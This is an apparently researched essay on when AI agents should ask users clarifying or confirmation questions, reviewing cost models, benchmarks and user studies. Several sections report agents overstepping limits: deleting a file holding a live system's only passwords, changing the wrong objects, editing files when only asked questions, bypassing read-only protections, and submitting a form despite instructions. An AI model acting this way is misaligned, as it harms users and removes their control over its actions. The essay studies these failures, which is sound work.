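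Making the agent think about its uncertainty may also distract it from the task. The average success rate across all tests was 28.6% with a single score, 27.8% with a record of past scores and 27.0% with two separate numbers. Matsnev found cases in which the agent spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was clear and very little on what to do. But the differences in success rate are small, and each combination of model and method had only 100 tasks per test.

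Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate small model, the clarifier, to decide when to ask and what. It looks at the conversation after each of the agent's tool calls and either asks the user a question or stays silent. During training, its reward for a question was

[log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)] / length of the goal

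where P is the probability that the clarifier's own model assigns to a written statement of what the user really wants. The reward is positive if the answer makes the true goal more probable, and zero if the clarifier asks nothing. Irrelevant questions tend to make the goal less probable by adding distracting text, so the clarifier learns to avoid them.

A second program played the user and revealed a detail only when asked specifically about it. Otherwise, the clarifier could have earned rewards by asking vague questions and getting every detail in reply.

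The researchers paired the trained clarifier with five different agents on simulated customer-service tasks in retail and air travel. It asked 1.2 questions per task and added only 0.3 steps, and the average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. An ordinary language model in the same role asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate, to 23.0%. Most of the trained clarifier's gain came from the airline tasks. There were only 50 of these, so the gain amounts to a few more successes per agent.

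Knowing the user's full intentions did not help the weakest agents much. One succeeded on 15.4% of tasks without clarification, 17.8% with the trained clarifier, and 18% when the researchers gave it those intentions at the start, so questions could not have fixed most of its failures. In a separate test that forced the clarifier to ask more often, success rose at first and then levelled off or fell.

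An agent that considers only information gain has little reason to prefer a confirmation question. Suppose its best guess has an 80% chance of being right and the other 20% is spread evenly over four alternatives. A truthful yes or no to the guess then provides 0.72 bits of information on average, while a complete answer to an open question provides 1.12. If users who say no also give the right answer, as in "No, send it to everyone," the confirmation question provides as much information as the open one, but no more. The advantage of the confirmation question is that it takes less effort to answer, but Deng and colleagues' reward doesn't include the user's effort, and their simulated users didn't get tired.

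### When the agent's confidence is wrong

If an agent is well calibrated, 80% of the guesses it makes with 80% confidence are right. The cost model requires a calibrated p, and overconfidence and underconfidence have very different consequences.

Suppose the agent believes its guess is 99.5% likely to be right, but the real figure is 80%. It proceeds without asking, and the expected time lost is 120 seconds, compared with 11 for a carefully checked confirmation. If it instead believes 80% when the real figure is 99.5%, it asks, and the expected time lost is about five seconds, compared with three for proceeding without asking. In this example, overconfidence wastes 109 seconds and underconfidence wastes two. The gap would be narrower if the model included interruptions, or the chance that a user who gets too many needless questions stops reading them.

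Language models tend to make the more harmful mistake, which is to proceed when they should ask. In Matsnev's tests of GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points, and the stated confidence was consistently too high. This was confidence in the agent's actions, though, and an agent can fail at a task it understood perfectly. Matsnev didn't measure the calibration of the score that triggers questions. But GPT-5.1 asked about only 11% of the underspecified shopping requests, so it clearly failed to catch most of the missing information in that test.

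An agent that asks for confirmation only when it has doubts will never ask about a misunderstanding it is sure of. If the manager's agent is certain that "the team" means sales-all, it won't ask, so better wording for the question won't help.

Developers can correct a confidence score that is consistently too high. A longer treatment of the navigation system, also titled *Making grounding decisions*, does this by sorting the recognised words and phrases into ten groups by confidence score and counting how many in each group were correct. The scores weren't probabilities, but higher scores went with higher accuracy, and a smooth curve converted scores into accuracy almost perfectly. But most of the scores were bunched around the middle, so they were still little help in identifying which words the system had misheard.

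The uncertainty threshold at which an agent must ask doesn't transfer well between models. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75, GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking on the household tasks, and the share of underspecified requests it caught fell from 48% to 4%. The same change raised DeepSeek-v3.2's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88. A developer who switches models without retesting the threshold could turn a cautious agent into one that hardly ever asks.

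### Checks during a long task

An agent that carries out a task in many steps can check with the user more than once. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied when it should do so. In the checks it tested, the user reviewed the steps the agent had already completed and said whether they were right. As with a confirmation question, the user accepts or corrects something specific, but only after the agent has acted.

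The researchers first watched eight people use three commercial or publicly available agents for tasks such as planning a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Most people handled errors in the same sequence, which the paper calls confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. They compared the final result with what they wanted and, if it was wrong, looked through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake. Then they told the agent how to fix the mistake and waited while it redid everything from that point.

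This sequence creates a trade-off. Frequent checks take time, but a mistake that goes unnoticed for ten steps leaves the user with more steps to search and the agent with more work to redo. Zhou and colleagues' model finds the schedule with the lowest expected time. If the user has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j, the expected time to finish the task is

T[i, j] = C(j) + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D(i+1…m) + F(m) + R(m…j) + V(m−1)]

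- C(j) is the time the user needs to check the work at step j.
- V(j) is the expected time for the rest of the task, with the best possible schedule from step j onwards.
- The sum covers every step m between i + 1 and j at which the first mistake could have happened.
- D is the time to inspect the steps up to the mistake, F the time to explain the correction, and R the time the agent needs to redo the work from the mistake to step j.
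- V(m−1) is the expected time to finish from the last correct step.

The probability of no error is the product of the steps' success probabilities. The probability that the first error occurs at step m is the probability that all earlier steps succeed times the probability that step m fails. The algorithm starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best next check from each point. If the user corrects something and the agent changes its plan, the algorithm runs again on the remaining steps.

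To test the schedules, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people from a university community supervise a simulated agent in three settings: filling an online shopping cart (8 steps), editing images (12 steps) and playing the cooking game Overcooked (16 steps). Everyone did each kind of task twice, once with intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. In the model, each step had an 87.5% to 93% chance of success, so the chance of completing a task without a mistake was roughly one in three.

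Intermediate checks reduced the average time per task by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The reduction was 17.4% for shopping, 7.5% for image editing and 15.6% for Overcooked. People spent more time checking in total, but each check took 38% less time. Time spent on diagnosis fell by 17%, and time spent redoing work fell by 22%. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks, seven preferred one check at the end, and two had no preference.

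The effect of intermediate checks on total time depended heavily on when the mistake came. They cut the time by about 29% when it came early and about 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, they added 4.5%, because the user had already spent time approving correct work.

The researchers planted a mistake in every run they compared, and each participant saw only one run without a mistake. Under the model's assumptions, about a third of runs should have been free of mistakes, and extra checks would only have added time to those. The preference for intermediate checks may also depend on having seen mistakes. *A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling* (Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg, 2004) found that users of a voice system preferred a single confirmation at the end when the conversation had contained no errors, and explicit confirmation along the way when there had been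 errors.

The agents that people use now may also make fewer mistakes than the simulated one. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, a 12-step task would finish without a mistake about 89% of the time, and the model would schedule fewer checks. The experiment also compared the schedule only with a single check at the end. It shows that some checks along the way can save time, but a simple rule such as "check every four steps" might have done just as well with real users.

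The scheduling model assumes that users recognise every wrong result they see, again a detection rate of 1. But participants missed an error in five of the 40 trials with real agents. Two of these trials involved hotel bookings, where it wasn't obvious what counted as wrong. One agent, for example, had picked a hotel that was slightly more expensive but closer to public transport.

The starting point is also correct by definition in the model, so it never schedules a check before the first step, which is where a confirmation question about what the user wants would belong. A misunderstood request is the earliest mistake an agent can make, and early mistakes wasted the most time in the experiment. That suggests a question before the start could save more time than a check after a few steps. Zhou and colleagues didn't test such a question, but they recommend that agents show users a structured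 plan before beginning.

The model accounts only for time and assumes that the agent can redo any step. If the manager's agent has already emailed the report to 45 people, a check on the completed step comes too late. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions also account for factors such as money and risk, and require a check for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent seems.

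## What current AI assistants are told to do and what they do

How often an agent asks the user a question depends partly on what its developer rewards in training and partly on whether the software around it offers an easy way to ask. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents on how they want their models to behave, but both leave the model much of the decision about when to ask.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want

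Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from them. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules, because situations often arise that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. It thinks rules make most sense when errors would be so serious that predictability matters more, when a model's judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. By that reasoning, the sales manager's agent should decide for itself whether to ask about the report's format, but a fixed rule such as "always confirm before emailing people outside the company" might suit the mailing list that includes contractors.

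Anthropic also distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following" and wants Claude to care about people's deeper interests and intentions. That is a reason to guess, since working out what someone means usually requires going beyond what they wrote. But Anthropic wants Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, which is a reason to leave real choices to them. It warns against "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help. The warning is about refusals and caveats, but an agent that asked a question whenever it was in doubt would be tiresome in much the same way.

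OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. Its core, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, is a "chain of command" that settles which instructions apply when OpenAI, a developer and a user want different things. The Model Spec also covers underspecified instructions. OpenAI expects a model working as an agent to "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". So the manager's agent could name the archive folder without asking, but it should take care over the email, which could mean asking first or choosing a step the manager can undo.

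Earlier versions of the Model Spec addressed clarifying questions more directly. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a model that works to understand the user's goals and "clarify assumptions and uncertain details". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the spec's rules, including "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" and "Avoid overstepping". A model can follow the first of these by stating an assumption and carrying on. The list labels the first a guideline and the second a user-level rule, so context can presumably override the first more easily.

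Neither company distinguishes confirmation questions from open ones in these passages. When a model asks a question, it has to choose between the two forms itself, unless the software sets the form.

### Question tools

A model can always ask a question by writing it and ending its turn. In Claude Code, it can also use AskUserQuestion, the menu tool that Tzolov copied for Java programmers. The model supplies the question, its options and a short header, and specifies whether the user may pick more than one option. The software then returns each question with its answer, and the model can ask more questions or continue the task.

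The application developer's code determines what reaches the model. In Tzolov's sample program for a text terminal, typed numbers reach the model as the labels of the chosen options, and typed words reach it unchanged. Pressing Enter without typing anything sends an empty answer, which could mean that the user had no preference, didn't understand the question or hit the key by accident. This hardly matters for a menu of holiday interests, but for "I'll email the PDF to these eight people, sound right?" the developer has to decide in advance how the program should treat an empty reply. A program that treated it as a yes would send the email to people nobody had checked.

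Numeric answers can also be misread. Suppose the agent asks how many old drafts to keep and offers "5", "10" and "all". If a manager types "2" because she wants to keep two drafts, the sample reads it as the second option and the agent keeps ten. The sample also accepts several choices for a question that allows only one. It is a short demonstration, and these faults would be easy to fix, but each gives the agent a definite answer that the user never meant.

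Tzolov also compares the tool with elicitation, a feature of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which is a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. With elicitation, the outside service requests the information and specifies the fields it needs in a fixed format. A flight-booking service could request a passport number this way without relying on the model to include it.

### Guessing when the request is unclear

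In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how coding agents handle incomplete requests in DevOps, the work of releasing and running software. They wrote 69 tasks, such as deleting stale branches of a code repository or rolling back a release, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. They wrote 32 versions of each task, 2,208 requests in total, and varied only how clearly the user stated the action, how precisely the user identified its object, and how much damage a mistake could do. The correct action was the same in all versions of a task.

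The agents ran without permission prompts. A program compared the state of the system before and after each run and recorded whether the agent had done the intended thing, changed the wrong object, or done more than it needed to. If the agent stopped to ask a question, the run ended.

| Agent software and model | Asked a question | Did the right thing and nothing more | Overstepped | Overstepped, as a share of runs in which the agent acted |
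| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% |

The paper's headline figure, that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary, covers only runs in which the agent acted. The abstract leaves out that restriction, as does some press coverage, including Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*. Of all runs, 27.0% to 46.3% crossed a boundary. One other column in the paper contains an error, because the runs that did the right thing, overstepped or achieved nothing should total 100% by the paper's definitions, but they total 115% to 121%. The figures in the table above do match the paper's separate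 count of how often each agent acted.

DeepSeek-v4 almost never stopped, so it did the right thing more often than the other models but also overstepped more often. A benchmark that counted only finished tasks would rank it first.

The agents did worst when the request didn't make clear which object the user meant. When the request named a unique object, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs where it acted. When the request fitted several objects, as in "the old one", this fell to 8.6%, and in 75.1% of runs the agent changed something it shouldn't have. A confirmation question would be of little help with an agent that guesses this badly, since the user would have to correct most of its proposals. A list of the possible objects to choose from would probably work better.

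The possible damage made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted on 65.5% of requests where a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% of those where it would spread to shared or live systems, which falls far short of carefully controlling real-world side effects. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini acted slightly less often on the dangerous requests in OpenCode (55.0% compared with 60.0%), but slightly more often in OpenAI's own Codex software (48.8% compared with 47.4%).

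The agents asked more often as the object of a request became less certain. But as the intended action became less clear, Claude Code's rate of asking rose from 30.2% to 63.1%, then fell to 49.6% for the vaguest requests. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing object gives the agent something definite to ask about ("Which branch?"), while a vague intention doesn't. A confirmation question might help here, because an agent can say what it would do even when it can't identify what is missing. Ji and colleagues didn't test this.

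How often a model asks can depend heavily on the software around it. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, where it tended to stop after a plan or a dry run without asking anything. Ji and colleagues conjecture that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit way to do it. They didn't test this by adding or removing such a tool, and the two programs presumably differ in other ways. For Haiku 4.5, the difference between Claude Code and OpenCode was much smaller.

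Two of the three models are small, and their developers have since released far stronger ones. The test also removed the permission prompts that might have stopped some mistakes. Still, it varied only the wording of each request, so it gives good evidence that these agents guessed because of what the user left out.

### Doing more than the user asked

An agent can also understand a request well enough and then do too much. In one scenario from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the user asks an agent to tidy a folder. The folder contains two junk files, some notes, a project description, and .env.old, which holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Deleting the junk and asking about the rest would have been safe. Three of the four coding agents in the example deleted the passwords.

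Qu and colleagues tested whether clearer limits would help by running 76 scenarios with and without a block of text headed "Scope of consent". Without the text, Claude Code did something outside the user's authorisation in 17.1% of runs, up from 0% with it. The press reported this result, but Claude Code was running GLM-4.6, which Anthropic did not make. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, removing the text raised the share from 3.9% to 15.8%.

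Playtech describes the missing text as a sentence that required the user's agreement, but according to the paper, the text spelled out what the user had authorised. So the experiment shows what happens when a user states the limits of a job, and provides little evidence about agents that ask for agreement.

The effect also shrank in a larger test of 500 scenarios that varied several features at once. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of the scenarios with no stated limits and 11.8% of those with explicit limits, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Qu and colleagues had picked the 76 scenarios in the smaller test by hand, and they treat the effect they found there as an upper bound.

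Qu and colleagues found a much bigger difference between agents. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks on average (74.8% compared with 69.9%), so it didn't avoid overstepping by doing less work. They call OpenHands an "ask-to-continue" framework and credit this policy for the lower rate. But they switched off its confirmation mode for the tests, so something else probably explains at least part of the gap. The absolute rates may also be a little high, because human reviewers agreed with the scoring program on only 19 of 25 runs it had flagged.

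*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested newer models in a more natural setting. The study cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through and had another model play the user for up to three exchanges. In one version, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. Kimi K3 edited files anyway in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the user asked why the agent had chosen a silent fallback and whether it might create duplicate tasks. Kimi K3 agreed that both were problems and edited three files.

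These counts include edits to comments and documentation, which a human reviewer didn't consider real violations, so the rates for changes to working code are lower. The judge and the simulated user were both DeepSeek models, which could have skewed the comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A person who asks "Why is this slow?" may well want it to be faster. In one session, Kimi K3 reasoned that the user's message was "a question, but it might be inviting a solution", and then edited the file. Given that uncertainty, it ought to have asked first. It could have answered the user and added "I'll cache the results, sound right?", which would have let the user decide.

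Explicit rules do restrain some models. In another of Lim and Neo's tests, agents had to change a read-only file and got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. After the researchers added a project rule against this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 sessions.

Unrequested changes are also common in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark that checks what coding agents change beyond what they were asked to change. Agents created unwanted test or draft files in up to 79% of runs on system tasks and modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs on file-management tasks. Both are the highest rates in their category, so typical rates are lower.

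Playtech reports another mistake, which Anthropic described in an October 2026 account of unintended behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in a form and stop before submitting it. It submitted the form, apparently because it expected a confirmation page to follow, but there wasn't one. An agent may skip its own check in this way when it expects a later one.

Playtech, citing The Information, reports that Anthropic is developing a model that handles incomplete instructions better. In the example, a developer asks the model to fix one bug, and it finds related bugs and asks whether to fix those too. Playtech notes that the question matters because the developer may have left the other bugs alone due to a planned migration or a freeze on changes, which the agent can't always see in the code.

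### How often agents ask, and what they gain

Ji and colleagues ended a run when the agent asked a question, so they couldn't measure whether the answer would have helped. Pu, Lee and Denton measured this in *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark from the AI data company Scale. They took well-specified tasks from three existing benchmarks, which cover tool use, office work in a simulated company, and software repair. They deleted details the agent needed or made them vague, then ran agents on the altered tasks.

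The researchers classified each missing detail by how agents performed without it in the runs. They called a detail outcome-critical if agents consistently failed, divergent if results varied between attempts, and benign if agents succeeded anyway. This gives a practical definition of a needless question as one about a benign detail. A request can look vague to a reader and still include everything the agent needs.

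The final set has 285 tasks. Agents could question a simulated user who knew what information the researchers had removed. Asking recovered a significant part of the lost performance, though usually not all of it. On the software-repair tasks, GPT-5.2 performed as well after asking as it had with complete instructions. But it asked far more often than the other models, and gained less per question than Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which asked more selectively. All three now have stronger successors.

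Pu and colleagues also varied how busy the user appeared to be, from a readily available supervisor to a busy executive. Agents asked more when the user seemed less busy, but their scores for partial progress were the same whatever the user's role, so the extra questions don't seem to have helped. When clarification failed, the models differed most in how good their questions were, how often they asked unnecessarily, and how often they misread the reply. The simulated user always knew the answer and never agreed to something without reading it, so these results don't test the main risk of a confirmation question.

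The best evidence on real use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. According to a summary by the software company Cosmic, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, and users interrupted it in 7.1%. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on simple ones, according to another company's summary, Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches, which is closer to a menu question than to a confirmation question.

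Cosmic takes these figures as evidence that Claude recognises its own uncertainty. That is possible, but a count of questions doesn't show how many were necessary or how often Claude guessed when it should have asked. Users' interruptions don't show this either, since people can interrupt only when they notice something going wrong. The 16.4% is also hard to compare with the 44.5% that Ji and colleagues found for Claude Code, because they tested mostly vague requests and counted whole runs, while Anthropic counted turns in ordinary work.

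*HumanAgencyBench* tested 25 chat models on requests that lacked crucial information. A model lost four points out of ten if its questions missed the most important gap. Support for the user's control was low to moderate across this and five other behaviours, such as leaving important decisions to the user, and it varied a lot between developers. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The benchmark also assumes that asking is generally better than guessing. The paper acknowledges that an experienced user may know a request is ambiguous and still prefer the model's best answer in one reply.

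### How training can produce guessing or needless questions

The reward used in training can push a model toward asking or toward guessing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model earns 1 point for completing a task and nothing otherwise, and that its best guess about the user's meaning has an 80% chance of being right. If asking a question ends the task unfinished, asking earns 0 and guessing earns 0.8 on average. The model should then learn to guess, even if the guess had only a 10% chance of being right. A harmless failure and emailing the report to 45 people would also both score 0.

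If a simulated user answers every question immediately and correctly, asking always scores 1, so the model should learn to ask even when it is 99% sure. A small penalty for each question corrects this. With a penalty of 0.1 points, asking has a higher expected score than guessing only when the guess has less than a 90% chance of being right.

Ji and colleagues use the first half of this argument to explain their results, saying that rewards for completing tasks favour acting over asking. They recommend rewarding a model for asking when the target or scope is unclear and for acting when both are fully specified. But they tested finished models and never varied the training, so their explanation remains a plausible guess. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, also only speculates that training on long tasks made its model too proactive. Lim and Neo confirm the behaviour but don't establish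 what causes it.

There is some direct evidence that training can reduce needless questions. Deng and colleagues trained a clarifier by rewarding it for informative questions, and it asked fewer than half as many questions as an ordinary language model in the same role. But nobody knows whether the same reward would work as well in a large agent that talks to real people.

*HumanAgencyBench* suggests that training models to follow instructions may conflict with supporting users' control. But its results show no consistent link between the behaviours it measures and either a model's general ability or its training to follow instructions. Comparing finished models also can't isolate the effect of one part of training, because other things differ between developers too.

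Training a model to follow a fixed rule about asking could also have wider effects. In Anthropic's experience, training Claude in even a narrow behaviour often affects how the model understands itself more broadly. For example, a rule to always recommend professional help when people discuss emotional topics might teach Claude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Anthropic describes this as its present understanding and cites no experiment for it in Claude's constitution. A rule to confirm every action might have a similar effect and produce an agent that asks in order to make the user responsible for the result.

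## Whether users accept being asked this way

"Users accept confirmation questions" can mean that they are willing to answer them, that they like being asked, or that they say yes to what the agent proposes. A sales manager might answer every question her agent asks and approve every proposal, yet still wish it would stop asking, so an approval rate can't show whether people mind being asked. The relevant studies measured how many questions people answered and what they clicked, or surveyed them about the experience. Most date from 2019 to 2023 and involve search engines or customer-service chatbots. That technology is now outdated, but people's patience has presumably changed less.

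### How many questions people will answer

*An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020) tested how long people would put up with questions from a product search system. Each participant read the description of an Amazon product, which then disappeared from the screen. The system tried to identify the product by asking a series of questions, each about whether a particular thing was relevant to it. Participants could answer "Yes", "No" or "Not sure", and could stop whenever they liked. After each answer, the system showed pictures of its 16 best matches.

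The system's questions differed from confirmation questions, although the replies look similar. The system always chose the question that came closest to dividing the remaining probability in half, as in a game of twenty questions, so by its estimate a no was about as likely as a yes. An agent that asks "You mean the sales group?" is proposing its best guess and expects a yes.

In one group of 53 people, the system used the correct answer to each question, whatever the person had answered. These people answered between 2 and 48 questions per product (median 7), with a median time of about five seconds per question. Although 98% said afterwards that the questions were easy, 17% of the group's answers contradicted the product's description. Wrong answers took only slightly longer than correct ones (medians of 5.1 and 4.7 seconds). Some of these errors may be due to the questions, since people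 answered a few of them wrong almost every time.

With another group of 48 people, the system relied on their own answers, mistakes included, as a real one would have to.

| | System used the correct answers | System used people's own answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions answered per product, on average | 11.4 | 21 |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |
| Would use such a system in future | 61% | 40% |
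| Stopped because they had found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |

The group that answered more questions was less satisfied. They seem to have kept answering because they wanted to find the product, so a large number of answers can be a sign of trouble. Zou and colleagues paid each participant $2.50 and assigned a product to look for, which may have made participants more patient than people shopping for themselves.

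About half of the first group said they would answer between 6 and 10 questions. An agent should rarely need to ask that many, since the clarifier that Deng and colleagues trained asked only 1.2 per task. But a shopper is at the screen waiting for the next question, while an agent's user may have moved on to other work.

### Questions that people can ignore

For some queries, Microsoft's search engine, Bing, shows a "clarification pane" above the search results. The pane contains a menu question with up to five clickable answers, which users can ignore and go straight to the results.

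Zamani, Dumais and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Clarifying Questions for Information Retrieval*, compared two versions of a search engine pane that offered candidate answers. Each version ran for a week with 2.5 million users. One had a clarifying question above the answers, and the other had the title "select one to refine your search". The version with the question got 48.57% more clicks. The paper doesn't give the underlying rates, so the rise could have been from about 2% of users to 3%, or from about 20% to 30%. People were more willing to pick an option when asked a question, but most of them may have ignored the pane either way.

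The Microsoft researchers also had 24 people use the search engine for their everyday searches for two weeks and interviewed them four times. Participants rated the pane 9.14 out of 10, one of the highest ratings for any feature on the page. They said it made them confident that the search engine understood what they wanted, and some found shopping less stressful because the questions reminded them of things to check. In an earlier round of five interviews, irrelevant questions didn't bother people much, and one participant compared them to eBay suggesting hair curlers to someone looking at iPhones.

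People can easily tolerate an irrelevant question when the search results are right below it. They are likely to be less tolerant of an agent that stops work until they answer, so they probably seem more welcoming to questions in search than they would be with an agent.

A second Bing study, *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020), analysed clicks across 74.6 million displays of the pane. Specific questions such as "Who are you shopping for?" got far more clicks than general ones such as "What would you like to know about…?", and the gap between two question templates could be as large as 500%. Different queries got different templates, though, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. The number of options made little difference. Panes with two options got 5% fewer clicks than average, and panes with three to five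 got 3% to 5% more.

Questions got fewer than half as many clicks when the query had several possible meanings as when it was about one subject with many aspects. The researchers suggest that when one meaning is much more likely than the others, the top search result often covers it, so users already have what they wanted and skip the question.

A question can be useful even when most people give the same answer. "What version of Windows are you looking for?" got a lot of clicks, and "Windows 10" got more than ten times as many as any other version. The researchers think people had assumed their version was obvious and noticed the ambiguity only after searching. An agent that knew these figures could ask "For Windows 10, right?" and would nearly always get a yes.

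Click rates also don't measure how much a question helps. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (Rahmani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also reports that specific questions work better than generic ones, but it reports that short and ambiguous queries benefit most from clarification. In the Bing data, people clicked more often after longer queries and less often after ambiguous ones. Both findings can be true if people often skip questions that would have helped them. The Bing researchers found 16.6% less dissatisfaction in sessions where people used the pane, but they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully representative, because they compared these sessions with the search engine as a whole, including queries for which Bing never shows a pane.

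### Good questions, poor questions and no questions

In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people search the web with or without clarifying questions, some of which were deliberately bad. The table gives an example question at each quality level from one task, planning a holiday in Bellevue, Washington, and the results for all four tasks.

| Quality | Example | Answers offered | Clicked when shown | Satisfaction when only such questions appeared (1 to 5) |
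| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | "What would you like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York?" | History, facilities, address and so on | 26% | 3.00 |
| Middle | "Do you need information about Bellevue in Nebraska?" | "Yes" or "No, Bellevue in Washington" | 66% | 3.63 |
| High | "Which Bellevue are you interested in?" | Five places and institutions, including the right one | 63% | 3.65 |

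Satisfaction averaged 3.33 among people who searched without any questions. It was lower with poor questions and higher with good ones, though the paper doesn't mark any of these differences as significant. In sessions that showed a question after every query, whatever its quality, satisfaction averaged between 3.17 and 3.32, so asking only when the question is good looks better than asking every time.

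The middle example is a confirmation question with a wrong guess, but it offers the right answer along with the "no", so the user can correct it with one click. Questions of this quality got about as many clicks as the good menu questions and left people about as satisfied. If the other middling questions were similar, a wrong guess may do little harm when correcting it is as easy as saying yes. But the study used only 24 questions. The researchers also wrote them by hand, so they knew which correction to offer, while an agent that guesses Nebraska may not have thought of Washington.

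Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023), in *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, reached a harsher conclusion from a large user study of web search. They found that middling questions do harm, as poor ones do, and suggest that people may be better off with no question in these cases. The two studies agree about good and poor questions but disagree about middling ones, where many of an agent's guesses would fall.

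### Confirmation compared with other forms

The best-known comparison of forms didn't favour confirmation. Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Resilient Chatbots*, showed people pairs of scripted conversations in which a chatbot had trouble understanding a customer, and asked which chatbot they preferred. In the banking version, the customer wanted to add her daughter to her credit card, and the chatbot's best guess was that she wanted to add a credit card. The researchers compared eight ways of handling this, including:

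- answering on the basis of the best guess without asking (silent action);
- repeating the opening prompt, which is close to an open question;
- stating the best guess and asking whether it is correct (a confirmation question);
- listing several possible meanings (a menu question);
- pointing out the words the chatbot didn't understand.

The 203 people in the final sample made 1,624 choices. They preferred the menu to each of the other seven responses, and pointing out unknown words came second. The confirmation question was in the bottom group and did not differ reliably from silent action, repeating the prompt or handing the customer to a human.

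The comparison put the confirmation question at a disadvantage because its guess was always wrong. Participants never saw the case it suits best, in which the agent guesses right and the user says yes. A menu has less of this problem because it offers several guesses at once. Participants were also reading about someone else's conversation, so they didn't have to do the typing that a yes would have saved. And when a chat assistant wrongly acts without asking, the user gets an irrelevant answer, which is less harmful than an agent mistakenly emailing 45 people.

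People who chose the confirmation question said it was polite and natural. They also liked that the chatbot showed what it had understood and checked before acting. Critics said it made the conversation longer. People liked the menu because it was quick and needed less typing, but some found it cluttered and unnatural. Participants with more experience of chatbots were more likely to choose the confirmation question, perhaps because they were used to it.

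In *Investigating User Experience of Chatbot Repair Strategies in Simple Versus Complex Tasks* (Rios, 2022), participants chatted with a researcher who was secretly playing the chatbot. The researcher misunderstood them on purpose, then repeated the prompt, asked for confirmation or offered options. Which strategy the researcher used made no difference to how people rated the experience, while an easier task did improve it. But the study had only 30 participants in six groups, so it could have detected only a very large difference. In *Conversational repair strategies to cope with errors and breakdowns* (2023), a study of customer-service chatbots, participants' comments suggested that the best approach might depend on what the customer is asking for.

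*Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) compared asking a menu question with answering every possible reading. It used 100 ambiguous questions, such as when the £20 note came out, where the answer depends on the series of notes. Three people judged each question, choosing between a clarifying question followed by one answer, a list of all the readings with their answers, or a draw. The majority preferred the clarifying question for 59% of the questions and the list for 33%, and there was no majority for the other 8%.

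The preference was weaker than those figures suggest. The three people disagreed on 72 of the 100 questions, and all chose the clarifying question for 23 and the list for five. They never unanimously chose the list when there were more than three readings, presumably because a long list takes more effort to read. They were also judging descriptions of the two approaches and didn't need the answers. The comparison matters mainly when an agent's output is text, because an agent can rarely act on several readings at once.

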